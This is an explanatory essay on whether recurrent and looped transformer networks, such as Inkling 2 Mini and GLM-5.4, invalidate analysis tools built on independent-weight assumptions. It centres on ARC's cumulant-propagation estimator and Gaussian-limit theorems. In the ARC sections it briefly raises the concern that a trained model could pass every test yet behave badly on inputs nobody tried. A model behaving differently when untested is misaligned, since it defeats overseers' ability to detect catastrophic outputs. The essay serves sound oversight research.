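# Do Recurrent and Looped Networks Defeat Analysis Tools Built for Feedforward Networks?

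## Weight sharing and the assumption in question

A neural network computes in stages. At each stage it multiplies a list of numbers by a table of learned numbers, the weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. An ordinary deep network, or feedforward network, has a separate table for every stage. A recurrent network applies one table over and over. Researchers used feedforward networks to develop many of their methods for predicting and explaining what a network does and for monitoring it while it runs. The mathematics behind some of these methods treats the weights at different stages as independent random draws. A network that reuses its weights violates that assumption from the second stage on. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the methods fail, invalidates only the proofs that they work, or makes too little difference to matter.

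This question had little practical importance when nearly every large language model used separate weights for each layer. In November 2026, two laboratories announced language models that run some of their layers more than once for each word. OpenAI's Astra model does something similar, to an undisclosed extent.

### Recurrent networks and unrolling

Write h for the state of a network, a list of n numbers, one for each neuron. The number n is the width. A feedforward network turns one state into the next by the rule

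hₜ = φ(Wₜ hₜ₋₁)

where Wₜ is the n-by-n weight matrix of layer t and φ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each number separately (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero). A recurrent network follows the rule

hₜ = φ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, such as the t-th word of a sentence, and a second matrix U feeds it into the state. The important change is that W no longer has a subscript, because the network uses the same matrix at every step. Weights reused this way are called tied, and weights that differ from layer to layer are called untied.

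Three steps of the recurrent rule look like this:

h₁ = φ(W h₀ + U x₁)

h₂ = φ(W h₁ + U x₂)

h₃ = φ(W h₂ + U x₃)

Substituting each line into the next gives a single formula, h₃ = φ(W φ(W φ(W h₀ + U x₁) + U x₂) + U x₃). This is a three-layer feedforward network with the same matrix W in each layer and an extra input at each layer. Rewriting a recurrent network like this is called unrolling, and the unrolled network gives exactly the same output for every input. Untying the network means replacing the three copies of W with separate matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. At a width of 1,000, this raises the number of entries in these matrices from one million to three million.

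Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, use unrolling to describe both kinds of network with one equation, hₜ = Wₜ₋₁ φ(hₜ₋₁) + U xₜ₋₁. They define the state h as the value before the nonlinear function φ acts, which changes the notation but not the network. In the recurrent case, all the W's are equal. To make weight sharing the only difference between the two, they also consider tasks in which input arrives only at the first step and the target applies only to the last, as is normal for feedforward networks.

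Because unrolling is exact, anyone can run a procedure written for feedforward networks on an unrolled recurrent network and get numerical results. But the argument that the procedure gives correct results on ordinary feedforward networks does not automatically apply to unrolled ones.

### Looped transformers

The transformer is the architecture behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Each layer updates these vectors, first with an attention step that moves information between tokens, and then with a small feedforward network that processes each token separately. In a standard transformer, each layer runs once before the model outputs its next token.

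A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing each output. This is separate from the repetition in which a language model runs again for every new token it writes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout. A few opening layers, called the prelude, run once. A block of layers then runs repeatedly, with each pass starting from the state the previous pass produced. A few closing layers, called the coda, run once and turn the final state into a prediction. One complete pass through the repeated block is called a loop.

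Some of these models also supply the input again at each loop, which researchers call input injection. If e is the output of the opening layers, z the running state and S the whole repeated block, three loops amount to

z₁ = S(e, z₀), z₂ = S(e, z₁), z₃ = S(e, z₂)

The model joins e and z end to end, and a learned matrix maps the double-length vector back to normal length before the first layer of the block acts on it. The starting state z₀ is typically random noise. Other models do not inject e into each loop. Ouro, for example, also has no opening layers, so the token vectors go directly into the block, and each later loop receives only the previous loop's output.

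This equation closely resembles the recurrent one, with e in place of xₜ, but differs in two ways. A classical recurrent network gets a new input at every step, while a looped transformer gets the same one again or none at all. Also, S is a stack of layers, each with its own weights, rather than a single matrix, so weights are shared only across repeated passes through the same layer. Blayney and colleagues count each execution of a layer as a "virtual layer", so two layers looped eight times make sixteen virtual layers with only two layers' worth of weights.

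Weight sharing is attractive because it allows extra computation without extra memory. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) compared different loop counts in one research model and found that more passes raised scores on long-context tasks but not on tests of factual knowledge.

### Which models loop

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which shared one set of weights across its depth and had a mechanism for deciding when to stop. In its short history of the field, *Looped World Models* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places ALBERT next, a 2020 language model that shared its weights across all layers, and then the larger models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers can download several of these and study their internals. Developers trained Huginn, Ouro and Parcae as looped language models from the start, and Parcae's design constrains the loop to keep the state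 from growing without limit. Researchers made others by converting ordinary pretrained transformers, including Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2, into looped models.

| Model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | random in training, 32 on average |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion (smaller version) | 4 |
| Parcae | 770 million (largest version in Blayney and colleagues' study) | adjustable |
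| Retrofitted Llama | about 1 billion | adjustable |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion | 3 |
| GLM-5.4 | 750 billion | 2 |

The number of loops is often adjustable. Blayney and colleagues ran Huginn, Ouro, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama for 128 loops, regardless of how many each model had used in training, to see where their states ended up.

Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, released the weights of its Inkling 2 Mini model on 20 November 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), twelve of its 24 layers run three times per token, which makes 48 virtual layers. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some of the weights in a layer. A mixture-of-experts layer normally selects its experts based on the current state, which changes from loop to loop, so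 a layer with tied weights can still use different weights on different passes. Alongside it, Thinking Machines released a research model with a variable number of loops, trained with up to five and tested with up to ten.

The Chinese laboratory Z.ai followed three days later with GLM-5.4. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes its announcement: "a group of weight-shared layers runs for multiple iterations". Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, gives the details. The first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice and the last 24 run once, for 106 virtual layers out of 78 real ones. Z.ai made the model by converting its earlier GLM-5 and training it further. When the second pass overwrote the state, the numbers in it grew from pass to pass and the later layers received inputs unlike any they had seen. Z.ai fixed this by adding a gate that controls, for each token and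 each pass, how much of the update is written into the state. After training, the first pass wrote only part of its update and the second wrote its update in full, so the two passes do different things even though they share weights. Z.ai had not released the weights when Maier wrote on 27 November.

Much less is public about OpenAI's Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, reported in September that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", another name for looping, in part of the model. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of the technique, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised more details later. A Chinese-language article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, relays Pachocki's statement that the computation graphs of current frontier models, including Astra,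 are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth, meaning the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another. That limit allows a few loops, but not hundreds of passes through a sizeable block.

Some smaller systems do run hundreds of passes or more. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a 7-million-parameter puzzle-solving model that keeps improving at hard Sudoku beyond 20,000 effective steps. The range from two passes to 20,000 matters because an error too small to notice after one reuse of a matrix may be very large after thousands.

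### What the tools assume about layers

The tools fall into three families, and weight sharing touches each of them in a different place.

One family treats the weights as random draws and works out what a network with such weights would do. It includes the theory of very wide networks, which describes a network by its kernel, a table of the average overlaps between its internal states for different inputs or steps. It also includes some mechanistic estimates, which aim to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights rather than from sampled runs. One example is cumulant propagation, which carries means, covariances and higher-order statistics forward through the layers. Methods in this family commonly work one layer at a time, using a summary of the state going in to compute a summary of the state coming out. The summary is enough only if the next layer's weights are independent of how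 that state came about, which is the independence assumption.

Lenses, probes and activation patching are another family of tools, which read or change the internal states of one particular network. A lens decodes an intermediate state with the network's own output layers, as if the network had stopped there. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover some fact from the state, such as the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In activation patching, the researcher copies a state from one run into another and observes how the output changes. None of these tools requires random or independent weights. A lens does require that intermediate states encode information in roughly the same way as final ones, and a probe may work at one depth and fail at another. To use any of these tools, a researcher must also specify where in the computation a state occurs. The layer number is enough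 in a standard transformer, but GLM-5.4 runs layer 30 twice, so the researcher must give both the layer and the loop. Blayney and colleagues handle this by applying a lens and training a separate probe at every virtual layer, then grouping some measurements by loop and others by layer.

The remaining family of methods tries to identify which weights produced an answer, or which training examples would have led to a different answer had they been missing. Many of these methods start from a derivative, which measures how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly. With untied weights, each weight acts in one layer, so its score is also a score for that layer's part in the computation. With tied weights, the derivative is a sum over every use of the weight. For example, if a network computes w·w·x, its derivative with respect to w is 2wx, of which wx comes from each use. The total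 is correct, but it does not show which use mattered, and two large contributions of opposite sign could cancel out. Methods that credit training data have the same problem, since they estimate how an example changed the weights and then how the weights changed the output. Some of them also treat each layer's weights as a separate block to reduce the computation.

### The independence assumption, stated exactly

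The premise is that the weights applied at a layer are statistically independent of everything the network computed before that layer. In symbols, Wₜ is independent of h₀, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁ taken together.

The assumption requires more than random entries inside each matrix. A recurrent network can violate it even when all million entries of W are independent of one another, because the state that W multiplies depends on W.

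Suppose that every entry of Wₜ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. If Wₜ is also independent of the incoming state hₜ₋₁, then fixing that state doesn't change the distribution of Wₜ. Each entry of the product Wₜ hₜ₋₁ is then a sum of n independent normal terms, so it is normal too, with mean 0 and a variance equal to the average squared entry of hₜ₋₁. This average is the only property of the incoming state that affects the distribution. When the network is wide, it also determines, almost exactly, the average squared entry of hₜ after the nonlinear function is applied. The next layer has a new, independent matrix, so the same calculation applies there.

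In a tied network, the argument still holds at the first step because h₀ is independent of W. It fails at the second step because h₁ = φ(W h₀ + U x₁) depends on W, so conditioning on h₁ changes the distribution of W. The new input x₂ does not restore independence, since U x₂ is only added to W h₁ and h₁ still depends on W.

In Bauer and colleagues' theory, the deep network's weights are independent across layers, while the recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. The equations for both networks include the overlap of each step's state with itself, but only the recurrent network's equations also include overlaps between different steps. These overlaps remain because a shared matrix maps similar states to similar results, whereas independent matrices would give unrelated ones.

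Training complicates the contrast because the independence assumption describes a feedforward network at random initialisation. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce one error, so W₂ may well depend on W₁ afterwards. In Bauer and colleagues' setting, training amounts to multiplying the factored distribution by a term that depends on how well the whole network fits its data. That term involves every layer at once and in general does not factor. A trained feedforward network can therefore break the assumption too, and if a method still works on such a network, it must work for some other reason. Showing that the assumption is false is therefore not enough to show that a method fails.

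### Two kinds of average

The word "average" causes much confusion in this area because it can mean two things. The average over weights is taken across many randomly drawn networks given the same input, while the average over inputs is taken across random inputs to a single network with fixed weights. A laboratory that wants to know how often its model will make a certain mistake needs the average over inputs. A good deal of theory instead concerns the average over weights, because the independence assumption is used to calculate it.

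A network with a single neuron and no nonlinear function is enough to show both. It multiplies its input x = 1 by one weight and then by another, and the weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Untied weights w₁ and w₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, give the output w₁w₂. Over random draws of the weights, this output has mean 0 × 0 = 0 and mean square 1 × 1 = 1. A single standard normal weight w used twice gives the output w². Its mean is 1, the mean square of a standard normal variable, and its mean square is the mean of w⁴, which is 3.

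| | Mean output | Mean squared output |
|---|---|---|
| Two untied weights | 0 | 1 |
| One weight used twice | 1 | 3 |

A calculation that wrongly assumed independence would give the tied network a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. That mean square is a third of the true value, and the calculation would not show that the output can never be negative. The size of the error depends on how many times the network uses the weight. After three uses, the tied and untied means are both 0, but the tied mean square is 15 while the untied one is still 1.

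Now suppose the weights are fixed and x varies, again with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared output is w₁²w₂² for the untied network and w⁴ for the tied one, which is the same formula with w₁ = w₂ = w. If w is 2, the tied network's mean squared output is 16. This calculation assumes nothing about where the weights came from, so anyone who knows their values can compute the exact average over inputs for either network.

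Real networks have nonlinear functions, and their averages over inputs are usually far too complicated to calculate exactly, so a mechanistic estimate has to approximate them. An author may justify the approximation by proving that its error is small for most random networks, but this proof reintroduces the average over weights. The estimate itself could use only the given weights and never assume they are independent, but the guarantee depends entirely on that assumption. The guarantee would therefore no longer hold if the weights were tied, and it would take a new proof or an experiment to find out whether the estimate was still accurate.

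The one-neuron example also exaggerates the effect of weight sharing. With only one neuron, the weight is applied directly to its own earlier output, whereas in a wide network each neuron's output mixes with thousands of others before it returns to that neuron.

There are three competing answers. The first is that weight sharing makes estimation much harder, because each reuse of a matrix adds to the correlations between it and the states it has already shaped, and a method has to track them. The second is that these correlations mostly disappear in wide networks, so tied and untied networks behave alike and the existing calculations remain valid. The third, held mainly by people who study trained models, is that the tools still work on a looped network if researchers apply them loop by loop and change them where a repeated layer requires it.

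## The view that weight sharing makes estimation much harder

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment, expects weight sharing to be a serious obstacle to estimation. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a wide random feedforward network without running it, often using a small fraction of the compute that sampling needs. In 2025, ARC predicted that random recurrent networks would be much harder, and that solving them might bring it a good deal closer to its general goal.

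### Why ARC wants estimates without sampled runs

The usual way to estimate how often a model does something is to run it on many random inputs and count. This works badly for rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) starts from a simple training scheme in which a separate catastrophe detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers search for inputs that trigger the detector and train the model to avoid such outputs. To do this, they need to know the probability of a catastrophic output. If that probability is one in a billion, they need about a billion runs to expect a single example.

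Knowing something about the model's structure can make estimation faster. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so that it fires with probability 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough for a rough estimate of the three separate probabilities, whereas direct sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs. ARC wants algorithms that exploit structure like this even when it is far too complicated for a person to follow.

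The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls such estimates mechanistic, but has no formal definition of the term. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For example, suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million. It outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, but the only available argument from the weights suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average, while a mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the predicted average of 0 for the rest.

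ARC is happy to rely on samples for data from nature, but it worries that training has optimised models' weights to look good on samples. A model could pass every test and still behave badly on inputs that nobody tried.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that mechanistic estimates never have to do worse than sampling. Averaging N runs gives an expected squared error of the output's variance divided by N. If ε² stands for 1/N, sampling takes 1/ε² runs and has an error of ε² times the variance. Under the matching sampling principle, every architecture has a mechanistic estimator that meets the same two standards:

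running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × (time for one run)

mean squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

In the full version, the estimator receives the weights and an explanation, which is advice about the network's structure whose length is at most a constant multiple of the weights' length. To keep the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC splits the network's input into two parts. One part is a context, drawn at random, and the estimator has to find the average output over the other part for that context. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each. A more practical version also requires an algorithm that builds the explanation during training, in about the time that training takes.

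A random network has no learned structure to explain, so ARC drops the explanation and treats the weights as the random context. The estimator still has to find an average over inputs, but ARC averages its accuracy over weights.

### How cumulant propagation works

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this problem. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain feedforward network, and φ is its activation function. Each input is a list of independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which carries a summary of the whole distribution of states from layer to layer.

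The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. They are related to ordinary averages by formulas such as

average of XᵢXⱼ = κ(Xᵢ) κ(Xⱼ) + κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

where κ(Xᵢ) is a mean and κ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) a covariance. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, and for an exact Gaussian they are all zero. At the input the algorithm therefore knows every cumulant exactly: the means are 0, the variances are 1 and everything else is 0.

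The next step is multiplication by the matrix W. If the state h has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then Wh has mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Higher-order cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of W for each index. The step is exact for any matrix, but it takes a lot of computation, because a table of order-k cumulants has nᵏ entries and updating it takes on the order of nᵏ⁺¹ operations.

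The activation function is harder, because it mixes cumulants of different orders. For each neuron, the algorithm takes a normal distribution with the neuron's estimated mean and variance and writes φ as a Hermite expansion. This is a sum of the polynomials 1, u, u² − 1 and so on, where u is the neuron's value after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Cutting the sum off at a given degree leaves the best polynomial approximation of that degree, in mean squared error under that normal distribution. If two neurons have jointly normal values zᵢ and zⱼ with covariance C, the covariance after the activation function is

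Cov[φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)] = aᵢaⱼ C + ½ bᵢbⱼ C² + …

Here a is the average slope of φ at that neuron and b is its average second derivative.

A few terms are enough because the terms shrink quickly. For example, let φ be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let the weights have variance 2/n, as in the paper. In the first layer, each z has a variance of about 2, the average slope of φ is ½, and the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 2/√n, or 0.125 at width 256. The first term of the formula is then 0.031, and the next is only 0.0006.

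The same series works badly for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself. Here C is 2, so the first term gives 0.5 when the correct value is 0.68, and making the network wider does not reduce this error. The algorithm avoids the problem by calculating variances directly from the averages of φ(z) and φ(z)². At higher orders, it similarly expands powers of φ whenever the same neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. Wu and colleagues call the resulting quantities power cumulants.

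The algorithm tracks cumulants up to a maximum order K and treats the rest as zero. With K = 1, it tracks the means, and K = 2 adds the full table of covariances. When K is odd, the algorithm also keeps one number summarising the cumulants of order K + 1, which for K = 1 is the total variance. Its output is the estimated means after the last matrix step. The mean squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. When Wu and colleagues removed the power cumulants and the extra number, the error stopped shrinking with width.

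### Results on random feedforward networks

One run through a layer of width n takes about n² operations, so sampling to a mean squared error of ε² takes on the order of n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the basic version of their algorithm takes the same order of operations, and that a faster version, which stores its largest table as sums of products of smaller ones, takes on the order of n/ε². For a network of width 1,000 and a mean squared error of one millionth, that means about 10⁹ operations instead of 10¹², ignoring constants. The proofs cover a fixed number of layers, independent normal weights and polynomial activation functions. The faster rate also requires ε² to be no larger than order 1/n², so it applies only when the user wants an accurate answer.

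The experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial. For each setting, Wu and colleagues drew five random networks and found the true averages from about 17 billion sampled runs. At width 256, the faster versions compared with sampling as follows.

| Hidden layers | Result for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's |
| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
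| 8 | worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a neuron's value exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. Its relative error was under 30% even for probabilities near two in a million, which are about a hundred times too small to measure with that many samples.

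Depth is the method's main weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends on K. Their measurements roughly agree for large L. With K = 4, doubling the depth multiplies this bound by 16, while the error from sampling does not grow with depth.

A long recurrent computation would be difficult for the method even if every step had its own weight matrix, because each step counts as a layer once the network is unrolled. A thousand steps at width 256 make L/n about 4, and raising K then makes (L/n)ᴷ larger. The number of operations in the faster version also grows with the square of the depth. Based on the leading terms of the paper's operation counts, at width 256 and K = 3 the faster version stops needing fewer operations than the basic version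 at around 27 layers. ARC lists networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width as an open problem even when the weights are untied.

### Where the proof uses fresh weights

To show that the algorithm is accurate, Wu and colleagues have to show that the cumulants it ignores are small. Their technical supplement does this one layer at a time. The step that needs independence is a result they call "Diagram expectations", which takes an expression built from the next layer's matrix and the current state's cumulants and averages it over random draws of that matrix.

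When the weights are normally distributed, the average of a product of matrix entries is a sum over all the ways of pairing the entries. A pair contributes 2/n if both members are the same matrix entry and zero otherwise. The proof can move the cumulants in the expression outside the average, as if they were constants, because they depend only on the earlier matrices, which are independent of the next one.

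That step leads to a bound on how combinations of cumulants grow with width, which in turn gives the sizes of individual cumulants. For example, the third-order cumulant of three different neurons is typically no larger than order 1/n. A similar argument, which also averages over the next matrix, bounds the algorithm's accumulated error.

With tied weights, this step of the proof fails at the second layer because the cumulants of h₁ depend on W. The average then includes pairs of entries of W in which one comes from the current multiplication and the other from inside the cumulants, and the proof does not bound these pairs.

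These extra terms may be tiny. Suppose a standard normal input is multiplied by two n × n matrices in turn, with weights of variance 1/n and no activation function. The total variance of the output is n on average if the matrices are separate, and n + 2/n if the same matrix is used twice. At n = 1 these values are 1 and 3, as in the earlier one-neuron example, but at n = 256 they differ by only about 0.003%.

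Two linear steps are the easiest case, though, with three possible pairings, of which separate matrices allow only one. After ten uses of the same matrix there are 654,729,075 pairings, and separate matrices still allow only one. Most of the other pairings contribute very little individually, but a proof would have to bound their sum, and the activation function makes this harder by putting W inside the higher-order cumulants as well. A reused matrix also acts on patterns it helped to create and might strengthen the same ones every time, whereas a fresh random matrix has no particular relation to the patterns from earlier layers.

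Wu and colleagues list networks with non-independent weights among the problems they leave open.

### Running the algorithm without its guarantee

Cumulant propagation takes the weight matrices as given, so a researcher can run it on an unrolled recurrent network by entering the same W at every layer.

New inputs at each step cause no difficulty if they are independent of one another. Once the weights are fixed, U xₜ is independent of W hₜ₋₁, so the cumulants of their sum are the sums of their cumulants. A looped network that receives the same input on every pass is harder to handle because its state already depends on that input. The algorithm would have to track the state and the input together as one longer vector. Wu and colleagues use this method for two networks that share an input.

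The estimate might still be excellent, but the theorem no longer rules out a large error from the cumulants above order K.

In one of the paper's experiments, the algorithm worked in a case its theorem doesn't cover. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. They used gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce an error, but computed the error by cumulant propagation with K = 2 instead of from samples. After the first few of the 256 steps, the smaller network's weights were no longer independent random draws. Training still worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the lack of good guarantees for partly trained networks. The networks were tiny and their layers still had separate matrices,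 so the experiment is only weak evidence about recurrent networks.

A researcher could easily test this directly by drawing a random W, running cumulant propagation on the unrolled network, comparing the result with a very large sample, and repeating this at increasing widths. If the error still fell like 1/nᴷ, the independence assumption would matter only to the proof. If the error levelled off, the algorithm would be missing something that weight sharing creates.

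### The argument from Turing-completeness

In a 2025 post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls random recurrent networks "much more difficult than the MLP setting, because of the weight sharing". ARC thinks interesting structure can arise by chance in random recurrent networks that would be far more improbable in random feedforward ones, because recurrent networks are Turing-complete. With suitable weights, enough steps and enough numerical precision, they can carry out any computation that a computer program can. A program performs a long computation by repeatedly applying a short set of rules, and a recurrent network does the same with W.

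Suppose that a useful pattern of connections appears in one random matrix in a million, and that a computation needs the pattern at ten steps in a row. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every step, so it has the pattern at all ten with probability 10⁻⁶. In a feedforward network, where each step has its own independently drawn matrix, the probability is 10⁻⁶⁰.

Structure of this kind could defeat an estimator that keeps only a short summary of each state. If a network stored a value or counted something, its state at step 50 could depend on step 1 in a way that does not show up in means and covariances. Winer's account of mechanistic estimation suggests the same concern. Winer wants to break a network into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that they cannot combine to produce behaviour the analysis overlooks. The steps of a recurrent network are simple, but they may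 not be independent because they share all their weights.

ARC thinks a solution would be major progress. Its argument starts with the universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The program plays the role of a network's weights, and every run stops after a million steps. Any other network can be rewritten as a program for this machine, with only a fixed amount of extra length. An estimator that worked for every program, given a suitable explanation, would therefore work for every architecture.

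Random recurrent networks are an easier problem, because the estimator only has to be accurate on average over random weights. ARC hopes to use compression to extend this to the general case. If a network has structure that misleads an estimator designed for random weights, a shorter program should be able to produce that network. The shorter program may have no structure left to find, in which case an estimator for random programs can handle it. The architecture has to be able to run the shorter program, which is why Turing-completeness is useful.

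The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since qualified the idea in its post on the feedforward results, where it says that the compression approach probably does not work quite as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights. The useful thing to compress could then be the function's output instead of the weights. Winer also concedes, in ARC's overview of its research, that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into advice for an estimator. Even a full solution for random recurrent networks would not complete that part of the plan.

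### How likely the structure is

Turing-completeness describes what some choice of weights can do, not how often a random draw produces such weights. When the number of steps is fixed, a feedforward network can copy any recurrent computation of that length by using the same matrix in every layer. The two kinds of network then differ only in how likely random weights are to produce such computations, and ARC's post doesn't estimate those probabilities.

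ARC scores estimators by their squared error averaged over random networks, which lets us estimate how probable structure would have to be to affect the score. Suppose a fraction q of networks contain structure that throws the estimate off by about as much as the output normally varies. Those networks add roughly q to the average error. At width 256 with K = 3, the target error is on the order of 1/256³, or 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the structure would hardly affect the score if q were much smaller than that.

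The most obvious structures are rarer still in a wide network. Perhaps the simplest form of memory is a ReLU neuron connected to itself with a weight of at least 1, which keeps a positive value from one step to the next if nothing else interferes. If the weights have variance 2/n at width n, a weight of 1 is more than 11 standard deviations from the mean at width 256, and the probability that a given neuron has a self-connection at least that strong is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰. At width 4, the probability is about one in 13.

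ARC's argument is therefore much stronger for narrow networks than for wide ones. It is also stronger if the estimator must reach extremely small errors, because rare networks then matter more. The matching sampling principle requires such small errors, since it applies to every ε, but the theorem of Wu and colleagues covers only errors that shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

The calculation makes it implausible that a small program would be wired together by chance inside a wide network, but it does not fully answer ARC. A network can also store information in a pattern spread over many neurons, and a random matrix may preserve some of these patterns without any unlikely weights. Whether they would mislead the estimator depends on how they change as the network applies the matrix many times.

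### Whether recurrent networks should come next

Winer, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, has questioned the choice of problem. In the discussion of the 2025 post, a reader brought up the known result that very wide random recurrent networks, like feedforward ones, have a Gaussian limit. Winer replied that such results mostly address a different question, because they average over weights and ARC wants the average over inputs.

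Winer was asked whether the Gaussian result had made recurrent networks more attractive as the next target, and he said it counted against them. Trained deep networks lack the Gaussian property, so ARC will eventually have to work without it, and Winer wanted to start doing so as soon as possible. Other candidates include random Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates), narrow feedforward networks, and wide feedforward networks trained in a way that removes the property. In its account of the 2026 results, ARC also says it is pursuing trained networks.

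Winer's doubt is in tension with the prediction in the 2025 post. The post treats random recurrent networks as hard because they might contain rich structure, while Winer worries that wide ones are too similar to the networks ARC can already handle to teach it what it needs. Both can be right if the rich structure appears mainly in narrow networks or at very high precision. But if wide recurrent networks behave like wide feedforward ones, cumulant propagation may already work on them, and solving that case would be a smaller advance than ARC hoped.

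## The view that wide networks behave the same with tied or untied weights

The Gaussian limit from the discussion with Winer is one of a group of theorems about random networks whose width tends to infinity. For a simple recurrent network that gives its output after the last step, the theorems predict the same distribution of outputs with tied and untied weights. Their proofs do not use the independence assumption, so weight sharing does not invalidate them. They are the best evidence that tying the weights of a wide network does little harm.

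### Gaussian limits for recurrent networks

Suppose a researcher feeds the same input to a network many times, drawing new random weights each time, and records one output per draw. In 1995 Radford Neal showed that if the network has a single, very wide hidden layer, the recorded outputs follow a normal distribution. With several inputs the outputs are jointly normal, so their means and kernel describe the distribution completely. A random function whose outputs are jointly normal for every finite set of inputs is a Gaussian process.

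Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, extended the result to nearly every architecture then in use, including recurrent networks and networks with attention. Earlier work had needed a new proof for each architecture. Yang instead defined a small programming language with three operations: multiplying a vector by a random matrix, adding vectors with fixed coefficients, and applying a function to each entry of a vector. A program can use the same matrix any number of times, which is how the language represents weight sharing. Under mild conditions on the functions, every network that can be written in this language becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows.

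One of Yang's examples is a recurrent network that reads two sentences, of seven and nine words, and outputs a number after each word. In the infinite-width limit, all 16 numbers are jointly normal, with a 16-by-16 kernel. In simulations at width 1,000, the numbers after the last word of each sentence already closely followed the predicted distribution.

The kernel of a wide network follows from a few rules, and only one of them involves weight sharing. If the same matrix W multiplies two vectors a and c, the covariance between corresponding entries of Wa and Wc is proportional to the overlap of a and c. If different matrices multiply a and c, the covariance is zero.

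Even if a recurrent network has a Gaussian limit, its kernel might differ from that of its untied counterpart. In *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, Yang (2019) finds that the tied and untied theories agree for simple recurrent networks. They disagree in general for gated networks, which use extra multiplications to control what the state keeps, and for residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, as transformers do.

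### Why reusing a matrix does little harm

In a tied network, the state contains some information about W, and Yang calculates exactly how much in the proofs. The calculation uses Gaussian conditioning, which Erwin Bolthausen had developed for the physics of disordered magnets.

Let the entries of W be independent normal numbers with variance σ²/n, and suppose that W has already multiplied a vector a to give b = Wa. This equation fixes what W does along the direction of a. It gives no information about what W does to vectors perpendicular to a, because for a normal matrix those products are independent of b. When the network later multiplies W by a new vector c, we can therefore split c into a part along a and a perpendicular remainder:

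c = r a + c⊥, where r = (a·c)/(a·a)

Wc = r b + W c⊥

The first term of Wc is a rescaled copy of the earlier result. The second is distributed as if a new random matrix had multiplied c⊥. The argument holds for any fixed value of b, so it still applies when c depends on b, as it does in a recurrent network.

The variances of the two terms also add up correctly. Writing |a| for the length of a, each entry of b has variance σ²|a|²/n, so the total for an entry of Wc is

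σ² r²|a|²/n + σ²|c⊥|²/n = σ²|c|²/n

by Pythagoras' theorem. A fresh matrix would have given exactly this variance. Both terms are also normal across the neurons of a wide network, so their sum is normal too. Reusing W leaves the distribution at the new step unchanged and only makes Wc correlated with b.

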